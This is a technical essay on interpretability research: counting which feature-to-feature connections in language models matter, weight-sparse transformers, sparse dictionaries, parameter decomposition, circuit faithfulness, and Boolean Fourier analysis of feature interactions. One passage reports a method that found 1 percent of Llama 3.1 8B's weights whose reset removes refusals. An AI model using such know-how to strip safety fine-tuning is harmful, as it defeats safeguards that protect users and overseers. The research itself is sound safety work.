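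A fourth feature is active on line breaks in code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but these are irrelevant because the direct path and the attention path carry nearly opposite position signals that cancel. Attention supplies the information that the surrounding text is code, but for spaces and tabs as well as line breaks. Strong negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature inactive on them. Each of these weights is hard to interpret alone, and they explain the feature only when considered together.

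### How many connections can go

Across all families, the most effective weights are nearly always helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective helpful weight in each family was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights are a mix of helpful and harmful, and the least effective weights do almost nothing.

Turner, Wu and Batson then removed weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70 percent raised the loss on new text by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The model's loss is 3.38 nats, and guessing every token with equal probability would give 8.32. Most connections can therefore be removed with little effect, but the remaining 15 percent is about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. When they kept only 1 percent, about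 as many weights as the original model has parameters, the model performed much worse.

To see whether a better score would let them remove more weights, they estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. The table shows the shares from the sample scaled up to all 331 million weights.

| Weights to keep | Share | Number | Multiple of the original parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
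| All with positive average helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million | 54 |
| Enough for 99% of the total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 |
| Enough for 90% of the total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 3 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it seems. About 13 percent of the sampled weights had no effect, so roughly 40 percent were harmful on average, and a split of 48 to 40 is not far from even. But the helpful weights in the sample reduced the loss by about 13 times as much in total as the harmful ones increased it. Turner, Wu and Batson also find that tens of percent of all weights are helpful beyond statistical doubt, though for many the benefit may be tiny.

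The second and third rows show that the benefit is concentrated, but they add up effects measured one weight at a time. Removing many weights together can do more or less damage than the sum. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, avoid this problem by learning to rank a model's components from the effects of removing many at once. At each training step they pick a random number of components to keep, replace the others, and adjust the ranking so that the top-ranked components preserve the behaviour under study. They used this method to find 1 percent of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that are enough to remove refusals when set back to their values before fine-tuning. The method ranked billions of parameters, but a dictionary of 30 million features has more than 50,000 times as many pairs as that model has parameters.

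Averaging over training text can also hide rare connections that matter for safety. Effectiveness is measured in nats per token, and the cutoff that removed 70 percent of the weights was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A connection that shifts the prediction by one nat on one token in 10 billion scores 10⁻¹⁰, below the cutoff. Its effect would also probably never appear in the 537 million tokens that Turner, Wu and Batson used. This pruning keeps the connections that matter for ordinary text, and a rare dangerous connection could be among the first removed.

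### More helpful weights than parameters

A model with 2.9 million parameters can have 8 million or even 158 million helpful connections because its virtual weights are not independent. For example, the 4,096 tokens and 4,096 logits have about 17 million direct connections, and the weight of each is the dot product of a token's embedding and a logit's output vector. Each of these vectors has 256 numbers, so about 2.1 million parameters determine all 17 million weights. Changing one number in a token's embedding changes that token's connections to all 4,096 logits. For the same reason, no edit to the original parameters removes just one virtual weight.

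One parameter can also serve unrelated features. Olah and colleagues describe a network that must double each of two features but has only one dimension to hold them. It stores one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. The network has two useful connections between features but learned only one number.

One regularity can therefore produce many helpful weights. If the output vectors of all French tokens share a component, a feature that points along it raises thousands of logits, and each of those connections is helpful. The result is therefore consistent with the earlier bound on how many pairs a model's parameters can specify, because that bound applies only to pairs that follow no pattern. If 2.43 percent of the pairs in a 30-million-feature dictionary mattered, there would be about 1.1 × 10¹³ of them, roughly 90 times as many as a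 model with 100 billion parameters could specify without a pattern. Either the share is much smaller in large dictionaries or most of the pairs follow patterns.

Inspecting connections one by one is practical only if few of them are real, and in this model many are. Turner, Wu and Batson doubt that any other score for single weights would do much better, because so many weights are helpful. They attribute this to the units in which they described the model. The same computation can need many connections in one basis (one choice of units) and few in another. For example, the rule "a token that ends a word leads to a token that begins one" takes a huge number of connections between individual tokens, but very few between groups of tokens. Their transcoder also had several features with mixed meanings, and the attention heads probably mix several functions.

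They have not found a better basis, but their scores can be used to test candidates. In a better basis, nearly all weights should be ineffective or harmful, leaving a short list of helpful ones. Even then, the effects of different paths would combine through the softmax, so the list alone would not be enough to work out how the connections act together. Researchers can also try to get a short list by penalising connections during training, instead of searching for one in a finished model.

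## Making connections sparse by training

If an ordinary model has too many real connections to list, researchers can train one to have fewer. The simplest approach is to limit each feature to inputs from c earlier features. A dictionary of n features then has c × n connections, whereas a fully connected one has about n²/2. Limiting inputs also limits interactions, because only a feature's c inputs can combine directly to activate it. The table shows the resulting maximum numbers for 30 million features.

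| Inputs per feature (c) | Connections | Pairs of inputs that share a target | Triples of inputs that share a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 3.6 × 10⁹ |
| 20 | 6.0 × 10⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁹ | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 | 3.0 × 10⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹¹ | 4.9 × 10¹² |

Even a limit of 100 inputs per feature would leave only one in 150,000 of the 4.5 × 10¹⁴ possible connections. But this limits only direct connections. With 20 inputs per feature, up to 400 features can influence a target through one intermediate feature, and six steps back the number could reach 64 million, more than the whole dictionary. Two features can therefore still interact through a long chain of other features.

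It is also unclear whether a capable model can work with only 20 connections per feature. The earlier estimate was that 100 billion parameters can specify about 4,000 arbitrary pairs per feature, so a model has room for far more. Researchers have investigated this by training models with few weights, training dictionaries with few connections, and splitting a finished model's parameters into parts, each of which it seldom uses.

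### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. Each training step updates the weights to lower the next-token loss, then sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Every weight can be nonzero at first, and the number allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. At the usual width of 2,048, that would leave a neuron with about two input weights, but the procedure avoids leaving any neuron with fewer than four.

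This approach needs no dictionary, because the neurons and attention channels are supposed to act as features. Each nonzero weight is one connection, or edge, and the models that Gao and colleagues compare have between 0.9 million and 14.8 million of them.

To measure how simple the models are, they wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask to remove as many parts of the model as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15. Removing a part means fixing it at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (whose weights are mostly nonzero) with similar pretraining loss.

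The circuit for closing strings has only nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quote of either type, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first to find the quote and copies the second to the end of the string. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the whole model, about 10 each, which a person could inspect without knowing the task. Other circuits have more connections. The one that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 edges, about 47 each, and components left out of this simplified description add another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace this circuit without examples of the task.

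Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits but makes its predictions worse. Adding weights while holding the number of nonzero ones constant gives both smaller circuits and better predictions. Gao and colleagues attribute this partly to the extra freedom in choosing which weights are nonzero. By the formula used earlier for lists of pairs, choosing 14.8 million weights out of 1.9 billion adds about 8 bits per nonzero weight.

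Gao and colleagues could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as an open problem. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, because graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers and handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the units for dense multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and all the others together about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues therefore expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, though they hope to build sparse models at the level of GPT-3 for research.

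To study an existing dense model, they train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before each attention and MLP layer. Besides the usual next-token loss, the training penalizes translation errors in both directions. It also penalizes differences from the dense model's output when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In a four-layer test, changing the sparse model's quote-type channel and translating the change made the dense model much more likely to produce a single quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

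### Dictionaries with few connections

A different approach leaves the model alone and limits the connections in its replacement. In a sparsely connected cross-layer transcoder, a learned mask multiplies each virtual weight by 0 or 1. The mask is the same for every input, so two features are either always connected or never connected. The model runs in two modes during training. In the first, features read the original model's activations as usual. In the second, they receive only what passes through the masked connections, together with the activations at the start of the model. The loss adds up four terms:

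- the reconstruction error in the usual mode;
- the reconstruction error in the masked mode;
- a term that keeps the masked mode faithful to the usual one;
- a penalty on the number of connections.

A preliminary trial on the six-layer model Pythia-70M produced a version with a median of about 100 connections per feature. Many of its features and connections were understandable. The error rose as the number of connections fell, and many features were never active. Like the method of Ameisen and colleagues, this method takes attention patterns from the original model.

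Memory becomes a problem when this design is scaled up, because a full mask has an entry for each pair of features. For 30 million features, that is 4.5 × 10¹⁴ entries, the same number the method was meant to avoid. One proposed fix is to use co-activation data to pick about 1,000 candidate inputs per feature and learn a mask only for those. This would reduce the number of entries to 3 × 10¹⁰, but it would exclude inhibitory connections between features that are never active together. Feature splitting also lengthens the lists of inputs. If the dictionary has no general animal feature, a feature that depends on whether the text mentions an animal may require hundreds of inputs, one for each species.

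Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, penalize connections in a way that needs less memory. They train two autoencoders at once, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output. Let xⱼ be the activation of input feature j and yᵢ that of output feature i. The Jacobian is the table of slopes Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, which measure how much a small change in xⱼ changes yᵢ. The loss is

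reconstruction error at the input + reconstruction error at the output + (λ/k²) Σ |Jᵢⱼ|

where k is the number of features that each autoencoder allows to be active per token. With 32,000 features on each side, the full table has about a billion entries per token. But an inactive feature contributes only zeros, so no more than k² entries can be nonzero. For k = 32, that is 1,024. Training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary autoencoder.

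The penalty greatly reduced the number of large slopes, with only a small loss in reconstruction quality at well-chosen values of λ. As a control, Farnik and colleagues repeated the training on models with random weights and found much less sparsity. The sparse connections therefore reflect something the language models learned.

However, the limit of 32 inputs per active output feature applies to each token separately. An output feature can have different inputs on different tokens, so the method doesn't limit the total number of connections over all text to c × n. The penalty is also averaged over tokens, so rare connections hardly affect it.

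Farnik and colleagues also found that changing an input feature by a large amount usually had the effect its slope predicted, with a nearly exact match for 97.7 percent of pairs. This makes the slopes a good measure of single connections, but it doesn't rule out interactions. The product x₁x₂, for example, is linear in each input when the other stays fixed, yet the slope for each input is the value of the other.

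### Decomposing the parameters

Parameter decomposition aims to split a network's weights into simple parts. Apollo Research (2025) introduced an attribution-based version in which the components must add up to the original weights, the model must need as few of them as possible on any input, and each must be as simple as possible. That method and the later *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) recovered known mechanisms in toy networks.

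Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model. They write each weight matrix W as

W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ

where c here labels a component. Each component reads one direction, V_c, and writes one direction, U_c. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. On every token, a second network assigns each component an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each component by a number m between g and 1 and checks whether the model's output stays the same. A component with g = 1 must stay, while one with g = 0 can be kept, removed or partly removed. The loss has five terms.

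| Term | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output when an optimizer searches for the most damaging allowed values of m |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when m is random |
| Importance | High values of g |
| Frequency | High values of g for components that many tokens need |
| Remainder | The size of Δ |

The first two terms matter most for interactions. Suppose two components cancel each other's effects on the output. Removing both changes nothing, so a weaker test could call both unimportant. Under the stricter test, removing only one would change the output, so both must count as important. If the output stays the same for every combination of unimportant components, then all finite differences among them are zero, at every order. An inspector could then ignore all interactions among the components that a token does not need.

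The test model has 67 million parameters and four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method up to 38,912 components in the attention and MLP matrices. It used about 10,000 of them and needed an average of 205 per token. When they repeated the training with between half and four times as many components available, the number in use stayed roughly constant, while larger transcoders used more features.

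The method does not limit how many connections a component has, but 10,000 components form only about 50 million pairs. The benefit is clearest for attention. In the second of the four attention layers, 15 components make up the queries and 48 make up the keys, giving 720 pairs. Apart from the remainder, each attention score is a sum over these pairs, so Bushnaq and colleagues could compare every pair at each head and distance between tokens. They found that one pair accounts for most of several heads' attention to the previous token. Ameisen and colleagues had worried that the number of such pairs would explode in a dictionary of millions of features.

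Keeping only the components that the method marks as needed makes the model less accurate. Its loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. The claim about combinations also fails in the worst case. After 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, the output differed from the original by a KL divergence of 0.83 nats, and after 160 steps by 25 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition needn't withstand every possible attack, but a safety guarantee would need a clear limit on which attacks it covers.

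There is also some evidence that the components are real parts of the model. *Exploration: Fine-tuning with Parameter Decomposition* reports that changing a single number, the strength of one component, destroyed the same model's ability to predict German text.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a trained model's weight matrix with a product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. The method fixes the total number of nonzero entries, K, which is also the number of connections, and chooses the entries that best reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of activations. In comparisons on single matrices, it used less than 1 percent of the data that transcoders and the method of Bushnaq and colleagues needed, and it usually produced circuits with fewer connections. But the connections run to single numbers in the model's activations,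 and one such number can be part of many features, so a unit with few connections may still depend on many features.

### Small, readable and unfaithful

A sparse explanation can be easy to read and still describe something the model doesn't do. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues on three tasks in ordinary English. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, and the circuits looked sensible. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 percent accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". A small circuit for a task is therefore weak evidence that the model performs that task.

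The sensible circuits had problems too. In one, an attention head spread its attention evenly over all the words, although it focuses on the name in the original model. Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. For example, a node that responded to male names in the original model responded to female names in the circuit.

The most serious test used new prompts. The model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the gender of the first of two people in a sentence. During pruning, the two always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The original model was right 81 percent of the time when both people had the same gender, so it was not relying on that shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points and kept the 77 runs that did well on the training task. Many of the resulting circuits used only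 the shortcut and failed almost completely on the new prompts.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is a bad idea. Individual weights can be studied without pruning, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) defends the sparse models at that level. Gao and colleagues also have some evidence that at least one circuit is faithful. Their bracket-counting circuit averages over all the earlier text, so they predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did, even without pruning. A correct prediction about unseen inputs is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a low loss on the task used for pruning.

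A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition suspects that the problem lies in removing everything outside the circuit at once. A large network has so many parts that pruning can usually find important ones whose effects cancel when all of them are removed. The circuit then gives the right answer because of interactions among the parts it leaves out. The commenter recommends removing random or adversarially chosen subsets instead, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. The adversary needs restrictions, or it can break a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. In *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the same team says that its results cast doubt on circuits found by other methods.

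Another objection to replacing dense models is that the replacement can reproduce a model's outputs by different means. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers from Anthropic, gives the example of a network that computes absolute values. If one input recurs often in the data, a transcoder could give that input its own feature, although the network has no such part. Bushnaq and colleagues expect their method to resist this because random masks would switch on many of the invented components at once and spoil the output.

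### The size of model each approach has reached

By late 2026, researchers had applied these methods to complete models only at small sizes.

| Approach | Largest test | Connections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues) | Up to 14.8 million nonzero weights out of as many as 1.9 billion | One per nonzero weight; about 10 to 47 per component in the circuits they studied by hand |
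| Sparsely connected transcoder | All six layers of Pythia-70M, except attention patterns | A median of about 100 per feature, or about 100n in total |
| Jacobian autoencoders (Farnik and colleagues) | One MLP at a time in Pythia-410M | At most 32 per active output feature on each token; no limit over all text |
| Parameter decomposition (Bushnaq and colleagues) | All attention and MLP weights of a 67-million-parameter model | No limit per component; about 50 million possible pairs |
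| Sparse factors (Yan and colleagues) | All 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small; one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B | The chosen number K of nonzero entries |

The test on Qwen3.5-27B shows that sparse factors can replace one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. It does not show that they could replace all of the model's matrices at once, because the errors accumulate. Even in GPT-2 Small, Yan and colleagues had to fine-tune the nonzero entries when they replaced every matrix. Nobody has trained a sparsely connected replacement for a model the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the number of inputs each feature would need is unknown.

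## When a few low-order terms describe a function

Limiting each feature to a few inputs does not determine how those inputs combine. Twenty inputs form only 190 pairs, but they have about a million subsets, and each subset could have its own joint effect. The list of effects to inspect would stay short if single features and pairs predicted nearly all of a behaviour. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) gives the standard account of when this happens for functions with on/off inputs.

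To use this theory, we can treat each of n features as either on or off, ignoring how strongly it is active. The function f then maps each combination of on and off features to a number read from the model's output, such as a logit.

### The Fourier expansion

Write xᵢ = 1 if feature i is on and xᵢ = −1 if it is off. Every function f of these inputs equals exactly one sum of the form

f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), where χ_S(x) is the product of xᵢ over the features i in S

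The sum runs over all 2ⁿ subsets S, including the empty one. This is the Fourier expansion, also known as the Walsh expansion, and the numbers f̂(S) are its coefficients. The order of a term is the number of features in S, and the degree of f is the highest order that has a non-zero coefficient. For example, the function that is 1 when both of two features are on, and 0 otherwise, is

AND(x₁, x₂) = ¼ + ¼x₁ + ¼x₂ + ¼x₁x₂

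The coefficient f̂(S) is the average of f(x)χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ settings, weighted equally. It also equals the finite difference over S, averaged over all backgrounds and divided by 2^|S|. The majority function has no pair terms because its pair interactions have opposite signs on different backgrounds and cancel in the average.

Two different products χ_S and χ_T are uncorrelated over the 2ⁿ settings, which leads to Parseval's identity:

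average of f(x)² = Σ f̂(S)²

The squared coefficient f̂(S)² is the weight on S, and the variance of f is the total weight on all non-empty sets. Dropping every term above order 2 gives a mean squared error equal to the total weight of the dropped terms. For the 235 features active on an average token, that would leave 27,731 coefficients to estimate instead of 2²³⁵. The approximation is good if f has nearly all its weight on low orders, which is called low-degree concentration. The table shows how some simple functions divide their variance.

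| Function | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two | 2/3 | 1/3 | – |
| AND of three | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 |
| Majority of three | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| XOR of two | 0 | 1 | – |
| XOR of three | 0 | 0 | 1 |

XOR is the worst case for studying features one at a time. Switching either feature always changes the output, but the direction depends on the other feature, so the average effect is zero. For an XOR of k features, also called a parity, all the terms up to order k − 1 together explain none of the variance. Large ANDs are difficult too, since single features and pairs account for only 5 percent of the variance in an AND of ten features.

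### Functions that depend on few inputs

A k-junta is a function whose value depends on only k of its n inputs. If input i has no effect, then flipping it leaves f unchanged but reverses the sign of every product that contains xᵢ, so the coefficient on each of those products averages out to zero. A k-junta therefore has degree at most k and at most 2ᵏ non-zero coefficients, however large n is. In a network that limits each feature to c direct inputs, every feature is a c-junta of the features that feed it.

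A function with only two possible outputs must be a junta if its degree is low. Nisan and Szegedy proved that such a function of degree d depends on at most d × 2^(d−1) inputs, which is four for degree 2. A logit can take many values, so this limit does not apply to it. For example, a logit that is the sum of all n inputs has degree 1 but depends on every input.

Ehud Friedgut proved a version for functions that are only approximately simple. The influence of input i on a function f with outputs 1 and −1 is the probability that flipping xᵢ changes the output when the other inputs are random. The influences add up to the total influence I, which equals the sum of |S| f̂(S)² over all sets S. I is therefore the average order of the terms, weighted by f̂(S)², so at most a share ε of the weight lies at orders above I/ε. By Friedgut's theorem, f agrees with a junta of at most 2^(C·I/ε) inputs on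 all but a share ε of the settings, for some constant C.

Friedgut's theorem is most informative for functions that take both outputs often. *On the structure of subsets of the discrete cube* (2016) explains that it applies to functions whose total influence is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. The limit on the junta's size does not depend on n, but it grows quickly with I/ε. With I = 3, ε = 0.1 and C = 1, the limit is about a billion inputs, which does not restrict a dictionary of 30 million features.

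A theorem from November 2026 gives a much better guarantee for functions with intermediate values, such as the probability of a behaviour. It proves Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis's conjecture that every polynomial f of degree d with outputs between 0 and 1 has an input whose influence is at least some fixed power of Var(f)/d. Older results guaranteed only an influence that shrinks exponentially with d. According to *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), David Turturean found the proof with an unreleased Anthropic model and a research system from the company Physical Superintelligence (PSI). PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) includes a complete formalization in Lean, a proof-checking language.

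The result means that a low-degree behaviour cannot spread its dependence thinly over millions of features. An inspector could look up the state of the most influential feature, fix it, find the most influential feature in what remains, and repeat. On most settings, the number of features to look up would grow only as a power of d, regardless of the dictionary's size. But the theorem applies only if f has low degree.

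### Noise stability as a reason for low degree

One reason to expect low degree is that a model has to work despite small disturbances. Suppose each input keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a new random value. A term of order k keeps only a fraction ρᵏ of its correlation with its old value. If x is the original setting and y the disturbed one, the noise stability of f is

Stab_ρ(f) = average of f(x)f(y) = Σ ρ^|S| f̂(S)²

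With ρ = 0.9, a single-feature term keeps 90 percent of its weight in this sum, a pair term 81 percent, and a term of order 20 only 12 percent. A function with high stability therefore can't have much weight at high orders. If the outputs are 1 and −1 and the stability is 0.95, the weight above order 2 is at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9³), or about 18 percent, and the weight above order 20 is at most 6 percent.

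Language models have some reason to be stable. Features overlap, so each active feature slightly disturbs the others, and a circuit that flipped its output at every small disturbance would make many errors. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) applies the noise-stability measure to transformers. This argument is weak for rare behaviours, though. An AND of ten features, each on half the time, is stable overall only because it is almost always off. When ρ = 0.9, its output changes on fewer than one setting in 1,000. But when it is on, the disturbance switches it off 40 percent of the time.

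The best general result of this kind for a single neuron concerns threshold functions, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a cutoff and −1 otherwise. Yuval Peres proved that the weight above order k is at most a constant divided by √k, whatever the input weights and however many inputs there are. The weight above order k can fall quite slowly as k grows. A majority vote over many features has about 64 percent of its weight at order 1, none at order 2 and 11 percent at order 3, and it still has about 5 percent above order 100.

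No general theorem shows that trained networks have low-degree concentration. No theorem about the architecture alone could show it, since a small network can compute a parity. If s is the number of features that are on, then

ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − …

is 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd. One layer of k neurons is enough for a parity of k features, with all its variance at order k. Training may make such functions uncommon, but that is a matter for experiments.

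### How rare features change the answer

All the results so far assume that each input is on half the time. Real features are rarely on, which can give the same function a very different expansion.

Suppose each feature is on independently with probability p. Let bᵢ be 1 when feature i is on and 0 when it is off, and rescale it to have mean 0 and variance 1:

zᵢ = (bᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

Products of different sets of these zᵢ are uncorrelated, so each function again has exactly one expansion, and Parseval's identity still holds. O'Donnell calls this p-biased analysis. An AND of k features is the product of the bᵢ, and each bᵢ equals p + √(p(1 − p)) zᵢ. Multiplying out gives

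weight at order j = C(k, j) p^(2k−j) (1 − p)^j

The total variance is pᵏ − p²ᵏ, and the share at order k is (1 − p)ᵏ/(1 − pᵏ). For an AND of two inputs, that share is (1 − p)/(1 + p).

| Probability that each feature is on | Variance of the AND | Share at order 1 | Share at order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 1/10 | 0.0099 | 18.2% | 81.8% |
| 1/100 | 0.0001 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
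| 1/128,000 | 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.002% | 99.998% |

The last row uses the average frequency of features in the 30-million-feature dictionary. When both features are common, A being on is good evidence that the AND is true. But if both are rare, B is almost always off even when A is on, so A alone predicts almost nothing.

Rarity has the opposite effect on OR and XOR. The table shows the share of variance at order 2.

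| Function | On half the time | On 1 time in 100 | Finite difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 33% | 98% | +1 |
| OR | 33% | 0.5% | −1 |
| XOR | 100% | 2% | −2 |

When features become rare, XOR goes from having no single-feature effects to having almost only single-feature effects, because the two features are so seldom on together that XOR, OR and the plain sum of the inputs nearly always agree. The share of variance depends on both the function and how often each combination of inputs occurs. The finite difference, measured with all other features off, doesn't depend on how common the features are, so it is the same in both columns.

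Some researchers, including Ma and colleagues, keep or remove random subsets of the features active on a prompt. If every subset is equally likely, each feature is on half the time, and the results describe how the features active on that prompt combine. An inspector can't infer from them that single-feature terms would predict behaviour across ordinary text. If only one of the two features in an AND is active on a prompt, removing features from that prompt reveals nothing about the AND.

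An inspector who measures error on ordinary text will see almost no effect from a missing AND. At p = 1/128,000, leaving out an AND of two features with an effect of size 1 adds only 6.1 × 10⁻¹¹ to the mean squared error, because the AND is true on about one token in 16 billion. On that token, the prediction is wrong by the full amount. The errors from many omissions add up, however. If all 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs had an AND of this size with random signs, the pair terms would contribute a variance of about 27,500.

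Friedgut's theorem is also less useful when features are rarely on. The theorem extends to p-biased inputs, but *Approximation of biased Boolean functions of small total influence by DNF's* (2017) notes that the approximating junta becomes too large to be useful when p tends to 0. For example, suppose 2 million features form a million pairs, each feature is on one time in 1,000, and a behaviour occurs whenever both features in at least one pair are on. On average, one pair is fully on per input, and the behaviour occurs on 63 percent of inputs. The total influence is only about 3, but a junta that is right 90 percent of the time would need about 1.5 million of the features.

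Hatami, in *A structure theorem for Boolean functions with small total influences* (2010), replaces juntas with pseudo-juntas. In a pseudo-junta, the set of inputs that determines the output can change from one setting to the next, as long as it is small on average. In the example, a complete pair is enough to determine the output, but the pair differs between inputs. An inspector of such a model could get a short explanation for every prompt and still face a list of a million pairs. *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (2026) lists how small a pseudo-junta can be as an open question.

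All of these formulas assume independent features. When features are dependent, products of different features can be correlated, and the variance no longer splits into a separate share for each order.

### Finding the terms from random samples

If a behaviour has low degree and its inputs are on half the time, the simplest way to find which terms are present is the low-degree algorithm of Linial, Mansour and Nisan. It estimates each coefficient up to degree d by averaging f(x)χ_S(x) over a single set of random samples, and treats all higher coefficients as zero. If f stays between −1 and 1, about 780,000 samples are enough to estimate all 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pair coefficients in a 30-million-feature dictionary to within 0.01 with 99 percent confidence.

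Small errors on that many coefficients would add up and make the prediction useless, so the learner has to discard the estimates close to zero. Eskenazis and Ivanisvili (2021), in *Learning low-degree functions from a logarithmic number of random queries*, proved that this works. A bounded function of low degree can't spread its weight evenly over a huge number of tiny coefficients, so the large ones contain nearly all of it. For a fixed degree and accuracy, the number of samples needs to grow only in proportion to log n.

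They also proved that no method can do much better. Two given inputs match on all N random samples with probability 2^(−N), and when they do, no learner can tell which of them determines the output. If N is at most log₂ n, this probability is at least 1/n. For 30 million features, log₂ n is about 25.

These sample sizes do not apply to text, because a token contains only one in 16 billion of all pairs, while a random sample with half the inputs on contains a quarter of them. Even with half the inputs on, the inspector would still have to compute the estimates, which would take about 3.5 × 10²⁰ steps for 780,000 samples and 4.5 × 10¹⁴ pairs.

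### Why computing time is the bottleneck

The gap between the data and the computing time needed to learn a function is clearest for juntas. About 2ᵏ log n random samples are enough to identify a k-junta, a function that depends on only k of its n inputs, according to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of learning with quantum and ordinary computers. For four relevant features out of 131,072, that is a few hundred samples. But the obvious method tries every set of four features, and there are 1.2 × 10¹⁹ such sets.

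Avrim Blum and Pat Langley introduced this problem in 1994, and faster methods have been hard to find. The low-degree algorithm doesn't help in the worst case, because a k-junta can be a parity of k variables, which has no weight below order k (*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, 2025). A parity is still easy to learn, because if "on" is 1 and "off" is 0, each sample gives one linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves the system.

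Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio combined the two ideas. Any k-junta either has a non-zero coefficient of fairly low order, which a direct search can find, or is a polynomial of fairly low degree in arithmetic modulo 2, which linear algebra can find. Balancing the two searches gives a running time of about n^(ωk/(ω+1)), or roughly n^(0.7k), where multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps. Gregory Valiant later reduced this to about n^(ωk/4), or roughly n^(0.6k). *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) describes finding a method whose exponent grows more slowly than k as a major open problem.

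The AI-generated results of autumn 2026 have helped only slightly. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results from an unreleased OpenAI model, includes 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science as of 7 October, none about learning juntas or parities. One result lowers ω to at most 9/4, which changes the two formulas to n^(0.69k) and n^(0.56k). For four features out of 131,072, the better one gives about 3 × 10¹¹ steps, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

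Noise makes parities much harder to learn, because a few wrong equations make elimination fail. The survey of quantum and ordinary learning gives a running time of n^(0.8k) for Valiant's method on noisy juntas. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (2026) cites evidence that a related problem, in which each sample involves only k inputs, also needs time that scales as n raised to a multiple of k. An inspector who studies a few features at a time would face something similar to noise, because the features left out also affect the output.

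### What chosen inputs add

An inspector of a neural network can switch chosen features on or off and read off f(x), rather than relying on random samples. Learning theorists call this a membership query, and it makes a junta much easier to find. The inspector starts with two settings that give different outputs and changes one of them on half of the inputs where they differ. The new output must differ from at least one of the old ones, so the inspector keeps the new setting and an old one with a different output, then repeats the process on the inputs where those two differ. With 30 million features, 25 steps find one relevant feature. Finding the two starting settings takes at most about 2ᵏ random tries on average, because the rarer output of a k-junta occurs on at least one setting in 2ᵏ.

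The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which Kushilevitz and Mansour turned into a learning method, finds large coefficients of any order:

1. Divide all sets S into two groups, those that contain feature 1 and those that don't.
2. Estimate the total weight of each group.
3. Discard every group whose weight is below a cutoff τ².
4. Divide the remaining groups by whether they contain feature 2, and continue to feature n.

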